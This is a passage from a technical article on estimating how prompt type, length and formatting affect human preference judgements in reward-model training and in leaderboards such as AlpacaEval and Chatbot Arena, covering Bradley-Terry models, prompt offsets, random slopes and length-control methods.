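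Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that if many preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may increase the weight of those features everywhere, including for samples where they are irrelevant. Their argument is theoretical, and the example above shows one way this can happen.

An experiment by Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, comes close to demonstrating it. They took pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, and made a training set in which the longer response wins 80% of the time. They then trained a reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter language model and tracked the part of each reward gap that doesn't depend on the prompt. This part rose quickly for pairs with a longer winner and fell for pairs with a shorter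 winner, so the model applied the majority's preference for length to the minority as well. But Mao and colleagues selected pairs by whether the longer response won, not by the type of prompt. The prompts may have contained no clue about which pairs belonged to the minority, in which case even an ideal model could not have separated them.

### Whether a network can learn separate slopes

Unlike a regression with one coefficient for length, a neural reward model takes the prompt as input, and the Bradley-Terry loss allows it to reward length in essays and penalise it in factual answers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss would give the right slope for length in both cases.

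Sun and colleagues prove a version of this under smoothness assumptions. As the number of pairs grows, a multilayer network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones. The guaranteed rate is slower for embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a prompt and response) with more dimensions, and embeddings from large language models have thousands. The theorem also limits only the average error over all pairs, so a network could meet the bound and still have the wrong slope for an uncommon kind of prompt.

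Existing reward models take some account of the prompt. For the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), a language model wrote a separate prompt for each of four responses that differ in style. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one is paired with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would prefer the same response for both prompts, so it would be right for one and wrong for the other and would score 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70.0% and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.7%. Both are better than chance, but they get about a third of the comparisons wrong, even though each prompt was written to call for a particular style. A bare question about a capital city doesn't indicate how long the answer should be.

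Networks learn separate slopes most easily when the wording of a prompt reveals its type, when the data contain many pairs of that type, and when the two responses differ a lot in the feature. Preference datasets often don't meet the last two conditions. By a rough calculation for the example, estimating the essay slope precisely enough to put it two standard errors from zero takes about 10 pairs. For factual questions, where the slope is weaker and the responses differ less in length, it takes about 260. These figures assume that the prompts are already sorted by type and that length is the only feature. A network has to learn the types from the data, and thousands of other features could also explain the same votes.

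As with Arena votes, no single prompt can supply that many pairs. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot ranking, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In preference data for reward models, each response typically appears in one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. The reward model must therefore compute scores with a function shared by all prompts, however flexible the network is.

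Learning the average slope also reduces the loss more than learning the exceptions does. In the example, a model that scores all responses equally has an average loss of 0.693. The single slope of 0.83 lowers this to 0.556, and separate slopes for essays and factual questions would lower it to 0.525. The single slope therefore achieves 82% of the possible reduction. If training stops early or includes a penalty on complexity, the model could easily fail to learn the difference between the two types.

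Another obstacle, according to Mao and colleagues, is that different training examples almost always contain different pairs of responses, because so many responses are possible. The same two responses rarely appear under another prompt with the preference reversed, so a model can reduce the loss by learning which responses look good in general. The researchers tested a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with others chosen at random. The reward gaps stayed centred around their original values. Prompt offsets cancel in a reward gap, so they can't explain this result.

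Reward models behave similarly on mathematical solutions. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) compares how they rank candidate solutions before and after various changes to the input. Removing the question changed the ranking least, and removing the first half of the solution steps changed it much more.

Neither result proves that reward models apply one slope everywhere. Some qualities, such as coherent writing, are desirable for nearly all prompts, and a worked solution usually repeats enough of the question for a reader to guess it. The type of prompt can also be clear from the response. An essay on the First World War is recognisable as an essay, so a network could reward length in essays and penalise it in one-line answers without using the prompt. This stops working when the same text could answer either type of request. A 300-word explanation might be too long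 for someone who wanted a quick fact and too short for someone who wanted an essay, and the network needs the prompt to distinguish these cases.

To see what happens when the data do contain such conflicts, Mao and colleagues copied half of the SHP pairs. In each copy, they swapped the winner and loser and added an instruction to the prompt to make the response as short as possible if the original winner was longer, and as long as possible otherwise. A model that followed the prompt could fit both versions, but ordinary training on the combined data produced a model with a strong general preference for the responses that had originally lost. Its average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons within prompts, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone. The base model again had only 1 billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better. Mao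 and colleagues use their estimate of the prompt-free part of the reward to correct such models during training.

### Training on ratings

Developers who train on ratings usually have the model predict each rating and minimise the squared error. Prompt offsets then no longer cancel. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the model's score for response $j$ minus its rating, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss into two parts:

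$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}$$

The sum on the right measures errors in the differences between responses. The last term is the squared gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't include. This term makes scores comparable across prompts, but it also lets the across-prompt effect influence the slope. If length is the only feature, regression on the six ratings gives the pooled slope of +0.006 and ranks all three pairs incorrectly.

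A network that takes the prompt as input can avoid this if the prompt's text predicts the average rating. The offset then accounts for the average, and the slope on length only has to fit differences within the prompt. But the text doesn't predict everything that affects the average. If generous raters happen to receive prompts with long responses, for example, length helps to predict their higher ratings, and its slope moves towards the across-prompt effect.

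Ratings can also be used without the offsets, by leaving the $\bar e^{\,2}$ term out of the loss. For two responses, the remaining loss is a quarter of the squared difference between their errors. Whether offsets matter in training therefore depends on the loss as well as on the form of the data.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known direct comparison of the two approaches. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each response on several five-point scales, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on the two kinds of judgement, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on the 2,985 comparisons in RewardBench.

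| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then strength-weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same two stages, with pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |

The best version of each approach scores about the same. The difference of 0.3 points between regression and strength-weighted Bradley-Terry training is well within the noise, since the standard error would be about half a point if the score were a simple proportion of 2,985 comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between the approaches matters little as long as the model uses all the information in the annotations, including the strength of preference. The direct choices do seem to add information that the ratings lack. When two responses had the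 same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, and pairs made from the ratings lose those preferences.

This is a weak test of whether prompt offsets harm training, because HelpSteer2 has hardly any for pairwise training to remove. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that only 2% of the variation in its training ratings lies between prompts, with an interval that includes zero. One possible reason is that annotators rated the two responses side by side, which may have made the ratings partly comparative. The difference in helpfulness between two responses correlates at 0.90 with the strength of preference.

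The training procedures also differed in other ways. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 6,766 for Bradley-Terry training. They trained the regression models for two passes through the data and the Bradley-Terry models for one, because more passes caused overfitting. For each model, they reported the saved version that scored highest on RewardBench itself. RewardBench measures overall accuracy, so two models with the same score could have very different length slopes for essays and factual questions.

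Experiments by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolate the offsets better. They trained small reward models on ratings with and without the $\bar e^{\,2}$ term, using the same data and settings. One dataset was the original HelpSteer, which has four responses per prompt and about 24% of its rating variation between prompts. Leaving out the term when training on it raised accuracy within prompts from 75.3% to 76.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 73.4% to 74.2% for one with 0.6 billion. The gains are small, but one would expect accuracy to rise if offsets distort the slopes.

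When they trained the larger model on pairs from HelpSteer2, leaving out the term lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 65.0%. These pairs had hardly any offsets to remove, and without the term the model couldn't use the information that the average of two ratings contains about how good the responses are. In both experiments, the settings had been chosen for training with the term, which may have put the version without it at a disadvantage.

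## Choosing an estimator for preference data

Preference data may contain several ratings per prompt, a ranking of several responses, or a single pair. An analyst can estimate the average within-prompt slope from any of these, but only ratings contain the prompt averages that the across-prompt slope requires. The number of judgements per prompt limits how far an analyst can study differences in slope.

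| Data for each prompt | Model | Effects an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Several ratings | Linear regression with prompt offsets | Within-prompt slope, across-prompt slope, and slopes for single prompts if each has many ratings |
| Several ranked responses | Plackett-Luce (the Bradley-Terry model for rankings) | Within-prompt slope and how it varies between prompts |
| One pair | Logistic regression on the feature gap | Within-prompt slope and how it varies with known properties of the prompt |

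### Ratings: fixed and random offsets

The simplest model for ratings gives every prompt its own offset:

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

If each $\alpha_i$ can take any value, least squares gives the fixed-effects estimate of $\beta$. This is the within-prompt slope $\beta_W$, which we also get by subtracting each prompt's averages before fitting. The offsets absorb everything that is constant within a prompt, including its task type, so the regression can't show whether essays get higher ratings than factual answers. It can still show whether length matters more for essays, because length multiplied by task type varies within a prompt.

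*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) fits this model to PRISM, a public dataset in which up to four language models answered a participant's opening prompt and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. Each of the 7,978 conversations has its own offset, and other terms account for which language model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen. The same participant wrote the prompt and rated the responses, so the offset also removes differences in how generously participants rate. Responses one standard deviation longer than others in the same conversation got 5.56 more points on average, holding eleven other features fixed.

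A hierarchical model instead treats the offsets as draws from a shared distribution with variance $\tau^2$, and usually assumes that they are unrelated to the feature. If ratings vary around each prompt's line with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated slope is

$$\beta_R = \frac{\beta_W S_W + \lambda\,\beta_A S_A}{S_W + \lambda S_A}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m\tau^2}$$

This is the pooled slope with the across-prompt part scaled down by $\lambda$. If all prompts have the same offset, $\lambda$ is 1 and the result is the pooled slope. As the number of responses per prompt $m$ grows, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the result approaches the within-prompt slope. In the original HelpSteer data, each prompt has four responses and about 24% of the rating variation is between prompts, which would make $\lambda$ about 0.44.

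Random offsets can leave a lot of bias in the estimated slope. The baselines in the six-response example are 6, 11 and 16, with a variance of 25. If the ratings also had a noise variance of 1, $\lambda$ would be only 1/51, but the estimate would be −0.0047 per word, less than half the size of the true within-prompt slope of −0.010. Length varies 24 times as much across those prompts as within them, so even a small $\lambda$ gives the across-prompt slope considerable weight. With 20 responses per prompt and the same spread of lengths, the estimate would be −0.0092.

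### Mundlak's regression and the Hausman test

In 1978, the economist Yair Mundlak proposed a regression that keeps the random offsets but adds each group's average feature value:

$$r_{ij} = \mu + \beta x_{ij} + \gamma \bar{x}_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $u_i$ is the part of the prompt's offset that average length doesn't explain. With $\bar{x}_i$ held fixed, a response's length can only vary within its prompt, so $\beta$ equals $\beta_W$. The coefficient on the average is the difference between the two slopes, $\gamma = \beta_A - \beta_W$. In the six-response example, $\gamma$ is 0.0067 + 0.010 = 0.0167 per word, which is also the slope of the baselines on average length.

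Dividing $\gamma$ by its standard error therefore tests whether the within-prompt and across-prompt effects are equal. An analyst with several features adds each feature's average and tests the extra coefficients together. The regression can also include properties of the prompt, such as its task type, that fixed effects would absorb.

The Hausman test, also from 1978, compares the fixed-effects slope with the random-offset slope:

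$$H = \frac{(\beta_W - \beta_R)^2}{\mathrm{var}(\beta_W) - \mathrm{var}(\beta_R)}$$

With one feature, values of $H$ above 3.84 reject equality at the 5% level. The numerator of $H$ depends on the same difference as Mundlak's coefficient, because $\beta_R$ is a weighted average of $\beta_W$ and $\beta_A$. In the example above, $\beta_A$ has a weight of 0.32 in $\beta_R$, and multiplying this weight by the difference of 0.0167 gives the gap of 0.0053 between −0.0047 and −0.010. If both tests use the same variance estimates, $H$ is the square of Mundlak's test statistic.

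Mundlak's version is usually more practical. The denominator of $H$ is valid only if the random-offset model describes the noise correctly, and it can turn out negative. Mundlak's regression works with standard errors that allow for unequal or correlated noise.

A non-significant Hausman test doesn't establish that the within-prompt and across-prompt slopes are equal. With 50 prompts, the across-prompt slope is estimated from 50 averages and may be too imprecise for the test to detect a difference. Some analysts switch to random offsets whenever the test doesn't reject. For a reward model that ranks responses to the same prompt, reporting $\beta_W$ whatever the test result is safer, though the interval will be somewhat wider.

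### Biases from small groups

A logistic model, $P(j \text{ good}) = \sigma(\alpha_i + \beta x_{ij})$, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Estimating a separate offset $\alpha_i$ for every prompt does not bias the estimate of the slope $\beta$ in a linear regression, but it doubles the estimate in a logistic regression with two labels per prompt.

Prompts with two good or two bad labels add nothing, because an extreme offset fits them perfectly. For a prompt with exactly one good label, the best-fitting offset makes the two fitted probabilities sum to 1, which requires $\alpha_i = -\beta(x_{ij}+x_{ik})/2$. Substituting this back gives

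$$P(j \text{ good}) = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_{ij}-x_{ik})\right)$$

The conditional logit from the previous section uses the full slope there, so this fit has to make $\beta$ twice as large to match the same labels. If the true slope were 0.5 per hundred words, a large sample would give an estimate of 1.0. For two responses that differ by 200 words, only one of which is labeled good, the implied chance that the longer one is the good one would rise from 73% to 88%.

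Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce the bias, because each prompt adds another offset to estimate. Collecting more labels per prompt does, but with ten labels the estimated slope is still more than 10% too large. The conditional logit avoids the bias because it doesn't estimate the offsets. Random offsets with Mundlak's extra term also avoid it, provided that the offsets depend on average length as the regression assumes.

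Small groups also distort the across-prompt slope, even in a linear model. The average length of two responses is a noisy measure of how long responses to a prompt usually are. Suppose the offset depends on this usual length, which varies across prompts with variance $\tau_x^2$, while individual responses vary around it with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The measured slope is then

$$\beta_W + \rho\,(\beta_A - \beta_W), \qquad \rho = \frac{\tau_x^2}{\tau_x^2 + \sigma_x^2/m}$$

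The noise pulls the across-prompt estimate towards the within-prompt slope. If the two variances are equal, $\rho$ is 0.67 with two responses per prompt and 0.91 with ten. If the true slopes are −0.010 within prompts and +0.0067 across prompts, an analyst with two responses per prompt would measure an across-prompt slope of only +0.0011, and Mundlak's test would understate the difference between the two effects.

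Measuring length doesn't require an annotator, so a developer can sample another 20 responses per prompt from the same mix of language models and average the lengths of all the responses, while using ratings for only a few. This correction would be wrong if raters judge each response against the others on the screen, because the relevant average would then be the average length of the responses they saw.

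### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ m \mid i) = \prod_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r_{ik}}}{\sum_{l=k}^{m} e^{r_{il}}}$$

Setting $r_{ij} = \beta x_{ij}$ and maximising the probability of the observed rankings gives the within-prompt slope $\beta$. Adding an offset to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction in that probability by the same factor, which cancels, so rankings don't provide an across-prompt slope.

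The six pairwise comparisons from a ranking of four responses are not independent. If the responses are equally good, each ordering has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. If the comparisons were independent, each ordering would have a probability of only 1/64, because the comparisons could also form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

An analyst can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to the six pairs, since any two responses in a Plackett-Luce ranking follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The estimated slope will be close to the true value in large samples, but the usual standard error will be too small. When features have little effect on preference, the correct standard error for rankings of four is about 29% larger.

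If annotators use the scale differently, their ratings can be converted to rankings, but this loses the size of the gaps between ratings. Chen and colleagues keep the gaps in part of their analysis by dividing each rating by the typical spread of that participant's ratings within a conversation.

### One pair per prompt

Mundlak's extra term can't help with pairs. Both responses have the same prompt average, so $\gamma\bar{x}_i$ cancels like any other prompt offset. A property of the prompt, such as its difficulty or topic, can affect the vote only by changing the slope on something that differs between the responses. For a prompt property $h_i$ and a feature gap $d_i = x_{ij}-x_{ik}$, the model is

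$$P(j \text{ beats } k \mid i) = \sigma\big((\beta_0 + \beta_1 h_i)\,d_i\big)$$

In the earlier example, people's slope was +1 per hundred words for essays and −0.5 for factual questions. With $h_i = 1$ for essays and 0 for factual questions, $\beta_0$ is −0.5 and $\beta_1$ is 1.5. Fitting the model requires only enough votes on each type of prompt, not several votes on the same prompt.

The property should come from the prompt's text and not from the two responses. If an analyst uses the pair's average length, the product term becomes

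$$\bar{x}_i d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{ij}^2 - x_{ik}^2)$$

which is what a squared length term would contribute for every prompt. The analyst then can't tell whether length matters less for prompts with long responses or has diminishing returns everywhere.

Fradkin and colleagues derived three prompt scores from text embeddings by finding the directions that best predict how the winning response differs from the losing one. They then let the slopes on all thirteen response features vary with these scores. When they repeated the procedure on two random halves of the training votes, the two versions of the first score had a correlation of 0.98. They estimated the slopes on the same votes they used to construct the scores, and their standard errors don't include the uncertainty from constructing the scores.

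"Both bad" votes are a partial exception to the cancellation. They give some information about the level of both responses' scores, because raising both by the same amount makes rejection less likely. But a stricter standard for the prompt makes rejection more likely, just as lower scores do. Fradkin and colleagues therefore let the value of rejecting both responses vary with the prompt scores, and they note that one vote per prompt can't determine this value separately for each prompt.

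### Random slopes and shrinkage

Known properties never explain all the differences between prompts. Random slopes allow for the rest:

$$b_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h_i + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0, \tau_b^2)$$

The model estimates the average slope, its dependence on $h_i$ and the remaining spread $\tau_b$. If a prompt has enough judgements for its own slope estimate $\hat{b}_i$, with standard error $s_i$, the model combines that estimate with the slope expected for similar prompts, $\beta_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h_i$:

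$$\tilde{b}_i = \beta_i + \frac{\tau_b^2}{\tau_b^2 + s_i^2}\,(\hat{b}_i - \beta_i)$$

Shrinkage moves each prompt's estimated slope toward the expected slope, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the expected slope is 0.4, the standard deviation of the true slopes around it is 0.3, and two prompts both have an estimated slope of 1.4. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.6, so its weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2 and the shrunken slope is 0.6. The second has a standard error of 0.15, so its weight is 0.8 and the shrunken slope is 1.2. If every pair differs by one unit of length, it takes about 17 votes to reach a standard error of 0.6 and about 280 to reach 0.15.

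A prompt with a single vote has no usable slope estimate of its own. The best-fitting slope is infinite if the longer response won and minus infinity if it lost, because the likelihood keeps rising as the slope moves in that direction. Shrinkage gives finite estimates, but they depend mostly on the prior. With a prior mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.3, one vote on responses that differ by one unit of length moves the most probable slope to 0.44 if the longer response won and to 0.35 if it lost.

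To estimate a slope for one prompt, a developer needs votes on several pairs of responses with different feature gaps, not just repeated votes on one pair. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that its video leaderboards accepted several votes on the same pair of generated videos in 2025. A thousand votes on one pair would show how often one video beats the other, but not which of their many differences was responsible.

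Fradkin and colleagues show how quickly shrunken estimates improve with repeated choices. In their simulation, a platform starts from the average user's tastes and updates its estimate of one person's tastes after each comparison. After ten comparisons, the platform gets 29% of the extra benefit it would get from knowing the person's tastes exactly, and after 40 it gets 58%. Each simulated person has the same tastes for every prompt, which may not be true of real people.

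### Assumptions behind estimates from single votes

A random-slope model can still estimate the average slope and the spread of slopes from one vote per prompt, but only by combining votes on different prompts. When slopes vary across prompts, the overall win rate rises more slowly with the length gap. With an average slope of 0.4 and a spread of 0.3, the longer response wins 59.7% of the time when the gap is one unit, compared with 59.9% if all prompts had a slope of 0.4. At four units, the figures are 78% and 83%. Nearly all the information about the spread therefore comes from pairs with large gaps.

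Diminishing returns to length would flatten the curve in the same way. The estimated spread of slopes is accurate only if the model uses the right curve for length, for example by taking its logarithm. The model also has to assume a distribution for the slopes, usually a normal one.

Estimating the average slope also requires an assumption, usually that the unexplained part of the slope, $v_i$, is unrelated to the gap. This can fail if language models write responses of very different lengths mainly for prompts where people want detail. Large gaps then go together with high slopes, and the estimate will be too high for prompts in general. Including task type in $h_i$ makes the assumption more plausible, because $v_i$ then only has to be unrelated to the gap among prompts of the same type.

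In their model of Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues attribute the random part of each slope to the user. They assume that tastes follow independent distributions, normal for all the style features, and are unrelated to the prompt and the responses. They also assume that the people who chose to vote have the same distribution of tastes whichever pair of models is compared. They treat every vote as independent, so they acknowledge that the spread in slopes may include changes in one person's tastes from vote to vote. By the same logic, it would include any differences between prompts that the three scores miss.

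They also tested whether the method recovers known values, using 100 simulated datasets of 80,000 votes each. Estimates of spreads above 0.25 were within 5% of the true value on average. Estimates of spreads below 0.15 were unreliable, and the estimate for headings averaged 0.08 when the true value was 0.01. The simulated votes satisfied all the model's assumptions, so the test shows how much data the method needs but not whether the assumptions hold for real votes.

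### Source models and annotators

The two responses in a pair usually come from different language models, so the quality of the source model doesn't cancel. An analyst can add a strength $\theta_m$ for each model:

$$P(j \text{ beats } k \mid i) = \sigma(\theta_{m(j)} - \theta_{m(k)} + b_i d_i)$$

The slope then excludes the advantage of models that are better on average and also write more. In the later turns of PRISM conversations, participants rated two responses from the same model, which removes $\theta_m$ completely. Chen and colleagues found a length slope of 1.84 points in those turns, compared with 5.56 in the first turn. Part of the drop could come from other differences between the first and later turns.

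Controlling for model strengths leaves most of the variation in response quality unaccounted for. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score the accuracy of every Arena response, and differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. They therefore include each response's accuracy score in the regression alongside 105 model strengths. But if a longer response is better because it explains something the shorter one leaves out, this control may remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

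Annotators can have their own slopes too. With repeated judgements from each person, the slope for annotator $a$ and prompt $i$ becomes

$$b_{ai} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h_i + u_a + v_i$$

where $u_a$ is the annotator's lasting deviation from the average. In PRISM, each conversation has one participant and one opening prompt, so the conversation-level part $v_i$ combines differences between prompts with changes in the participant's judgement. Chen and colleagues estimate both parts. For length, the lasting differences between participants have a standard deviation of 0.17, against an average slope of 0.23 (both in standard deviations of ratings per standard deviation of length). The conversation-level part was as large or larger for most features.

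Individual slopes were nevertheless almost impossible to estimate from a median of six conversations per person. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's slopes from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average across features. Simulations in which slopes varied by the fitted amount also gave correlations below 0.05, so the low correlation doesn't contradict the evidence that people differ. An analyst can therefore have good evidence that slopes vary without being able to identify which people or prompts have steep ones.

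Public voting sites provide even less data per person. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard built from votes during ordinary chats, finds that about 60% of participants cast three or fewer votes. For such data, $u_a$ is useful mainly for representing the spread among participants.

### Standard errors and data splits

Judgements of responses to the same prompt tend to have correlated errors, because the prompt's slope differs from the average and the judgements often involve the same responses. Standard errors clustered by prompt allow for any correlation within a prompt and assume independence only between prompts. With 500 prompts and six pairs from each, they treat the data as 500 independent clusters rather than 3,000 independent votes.

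If each annotator judges many prompts, the errors in that annotator's votes can also be correlated across prompts. Chen and colleagues cluster by participant, which covers both sources of correlation because every conversation belongs to one participant. When many annotators judge the same prompts, an analyst needs two-way clustering by prompt and annotator.

Clustering by prompt can make a difference only when some prompts have more than one vote, as popular prompts do on Arena. As of July 2025, LMArena capped the number of votes it kept for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. An analyst can treat identical prompts as one cluster, and can do the same with successive turns of one conversation.

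Analysts should keep the same clusters whole when they divide data for training and testing. If two responses to a prompt are in the training set and two are in the test set, a flexible model can use what it learned about that prompt, and the test overstates how well it will do on new prompts. Near-identical prompts split between the two sets cause the same problem. Analysts who want to predict preferences for new annotators should also keep each annotator's votes in one set. Chen and colleagues use ten groups of participants and choose the feature scaling and the amount of shrinkage without the test group's data.

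### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model acts as the judge. It compares an evaluated model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $i$, they fit

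$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid i) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{d_i}{s_m}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\delta_i\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the length gap, $s_m$ is the standard deviation of that gap for the model, and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The tanh function limits the effect of very large gaps. To get the length-controlled win rate, they remove the length term and average the remaining probability over the instructions.

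Difficulty doesn't cancel here because its coefficient differs for each model, which lets a model do better against the baseline on some instructions than on others. The researchers can estimate each instruction's difficulty because more than 120 models answered every instruction. They first estimate the difficulties from all the models together, then reuse them when fitting each model's other coefficients, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

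The length slope $\phi_m$ depends on the evaluated model but is the same for all 805 instructions. If the judge rewards length in essays and penalises it in factual answers, $\phi_m$ is a weighted average of the two effects, and removing the length term corrects neither type of instruction properly. The data could support a random slope for each instruction, since each has over 120 judgements with different length gaps. But all the judgements for an instruction compare against the same baseline response, and the slopes would describe the judge's preferences rather than people's.

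The length correction works well for ranking models. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model for concise and for detailed responses, and its win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard rose from 0.94 to 0.98. These results are based on averages over all the instructions, so a method can do well on them even if its length slope is wrong for a minority of prompts.

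The regression also shrinks $\phi_m$ towards zero to prevent cheating. Someone could cut all of a model's poor responses to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. Doing this to GPT-4's responses gave an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%, but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% without shrinkage and 12.2% with it.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's responses are always much longer than the baseline's, the win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

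### Arena's style control

Arena has had style control since August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added style features to the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, use the gaps in length and in the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. In the notation used here, their model is

$$P(j \text{ beats } k \mid i) = \sigma\Big(\theta_{m(j)} - \theta_{m(k)} + \sum_f \beta_f z_{if}\Big), \qquad z_{i,\text{length}} = \frac{x_{ij}-x_{ik}}{x_{ij}+x_{ik}}$$

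with a final rescaling of each gap that makes the coefficients comparable. The model has a strength for each source model and one slope per feature, and the slopes are the same for every prompt. It has no random slopes and no terms for the annotator.

Arena divides the difference in length by the total length, so the effect of an extra token depends on how long the responses are. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a gap of 0.02. The formula equals $\tanh(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(x_{ij}/x_{ik}))$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. AlpacaEval applies tanh to the raw difference, so an extra 100 characters count equally in a one-line answer and an essay. Arena's version can't represent prompts for which people prefer the shorter response.

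Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the length slope includes some of the benefit of the reasoning. Scale AI uses almost the same statistical model but adds terms for loading time and for the AI model the user was already talking to. Its users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

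The current code has the same basic form. LMArena's *arena rank* describes it as a Bradley-Terry model with an extension for contextual features, which the style-controlled leaderboards use. The code also gives less weight to votes on frequently sampled models, and LMArena improved this weighting in July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) states that the weighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. It corrects for the mix of models but not for the mix of prompts, which still affects a slope shared by all prompts.

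Arena found that a common slope doesn't suit search prompts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for the search leaderboard again. Arena could instead have multiplied each feature gap by an indicator for search prompts, which would have given each type of prompt its own slope in a single regression.

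In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from private chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the response on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term for each of these effects. Both responses in a comparison come from the same type of chat, so the chat type can affect the result only through something that differs between them, here their position on the screen. Only one of the two models may share a company with the earlier replies, so that term works like any other feature. The new votes also involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. If people's length slope differs for these prompts, Arena's common slope will change as the votes accumulate, even if nobody's preferences change.

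## How human preferences for length and formatting vary with the prompt

The slopes for essays and factual questions in the earlier examples were invented, but studies of human votes and ratings give real figures for three quantities that are easy to confuse: the average within-prompt slope, its variation between prompts, and its variation between people. If tables make no difference to the win rate on average, that could be because nobody cares about them, because people want them for comparing laptops but not in a condolence letter, or because half of all users like them everywhere and the other half dislike them everywhere. A reward model given only the prompt and the response can improve on the average slope only in the second case.

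### Average preferences

Fradkin and colleagues estimated their preference model on 115,396 Arena votes. On the average prompt, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, if both come from the same model and match in judged accuracy and the twelve other features. A response with a perfect accuracy score of 10 beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time. Formatting matters much less on average. Including a table raises the win rate to 54%, and an increase of one standard deviation in bold text, headings or list items raises it by at most 1.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found in 2024 that length dominated the other style features on Arena.

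The PRISM ratings show the same order. Among the twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured in 29,347 responses, length has the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, followed by relevance to the prompt at 3.69. Lists and headings add 1.93 points, while refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" subtract 2.14.

These twelve features explain only a small part of why one response in a conversation gets a higher rating than another. Participants had said in a survey how much they valued seven attributes, such as helpfulness and creativity, and seven of the features are text measures meant to approximate those attributes. The survey didn't ask about the other five, which are length, lists and headings, refusal language, positive sentiment and phrases of praise.

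| Included in the regression | Within-conversation variance explained |
|---|---|
| Source model and screen position | 19.5% |
| Those and the seven surveyed attributes | 22.6% |
| Those and the five other features | 23.1% |
| All of the above | 25.6% |

Five features, including length and formatting, explain 3.6 percentage points more of the variation than the source model and position alone. About three quarters of the variation remains unexplained with everything included.

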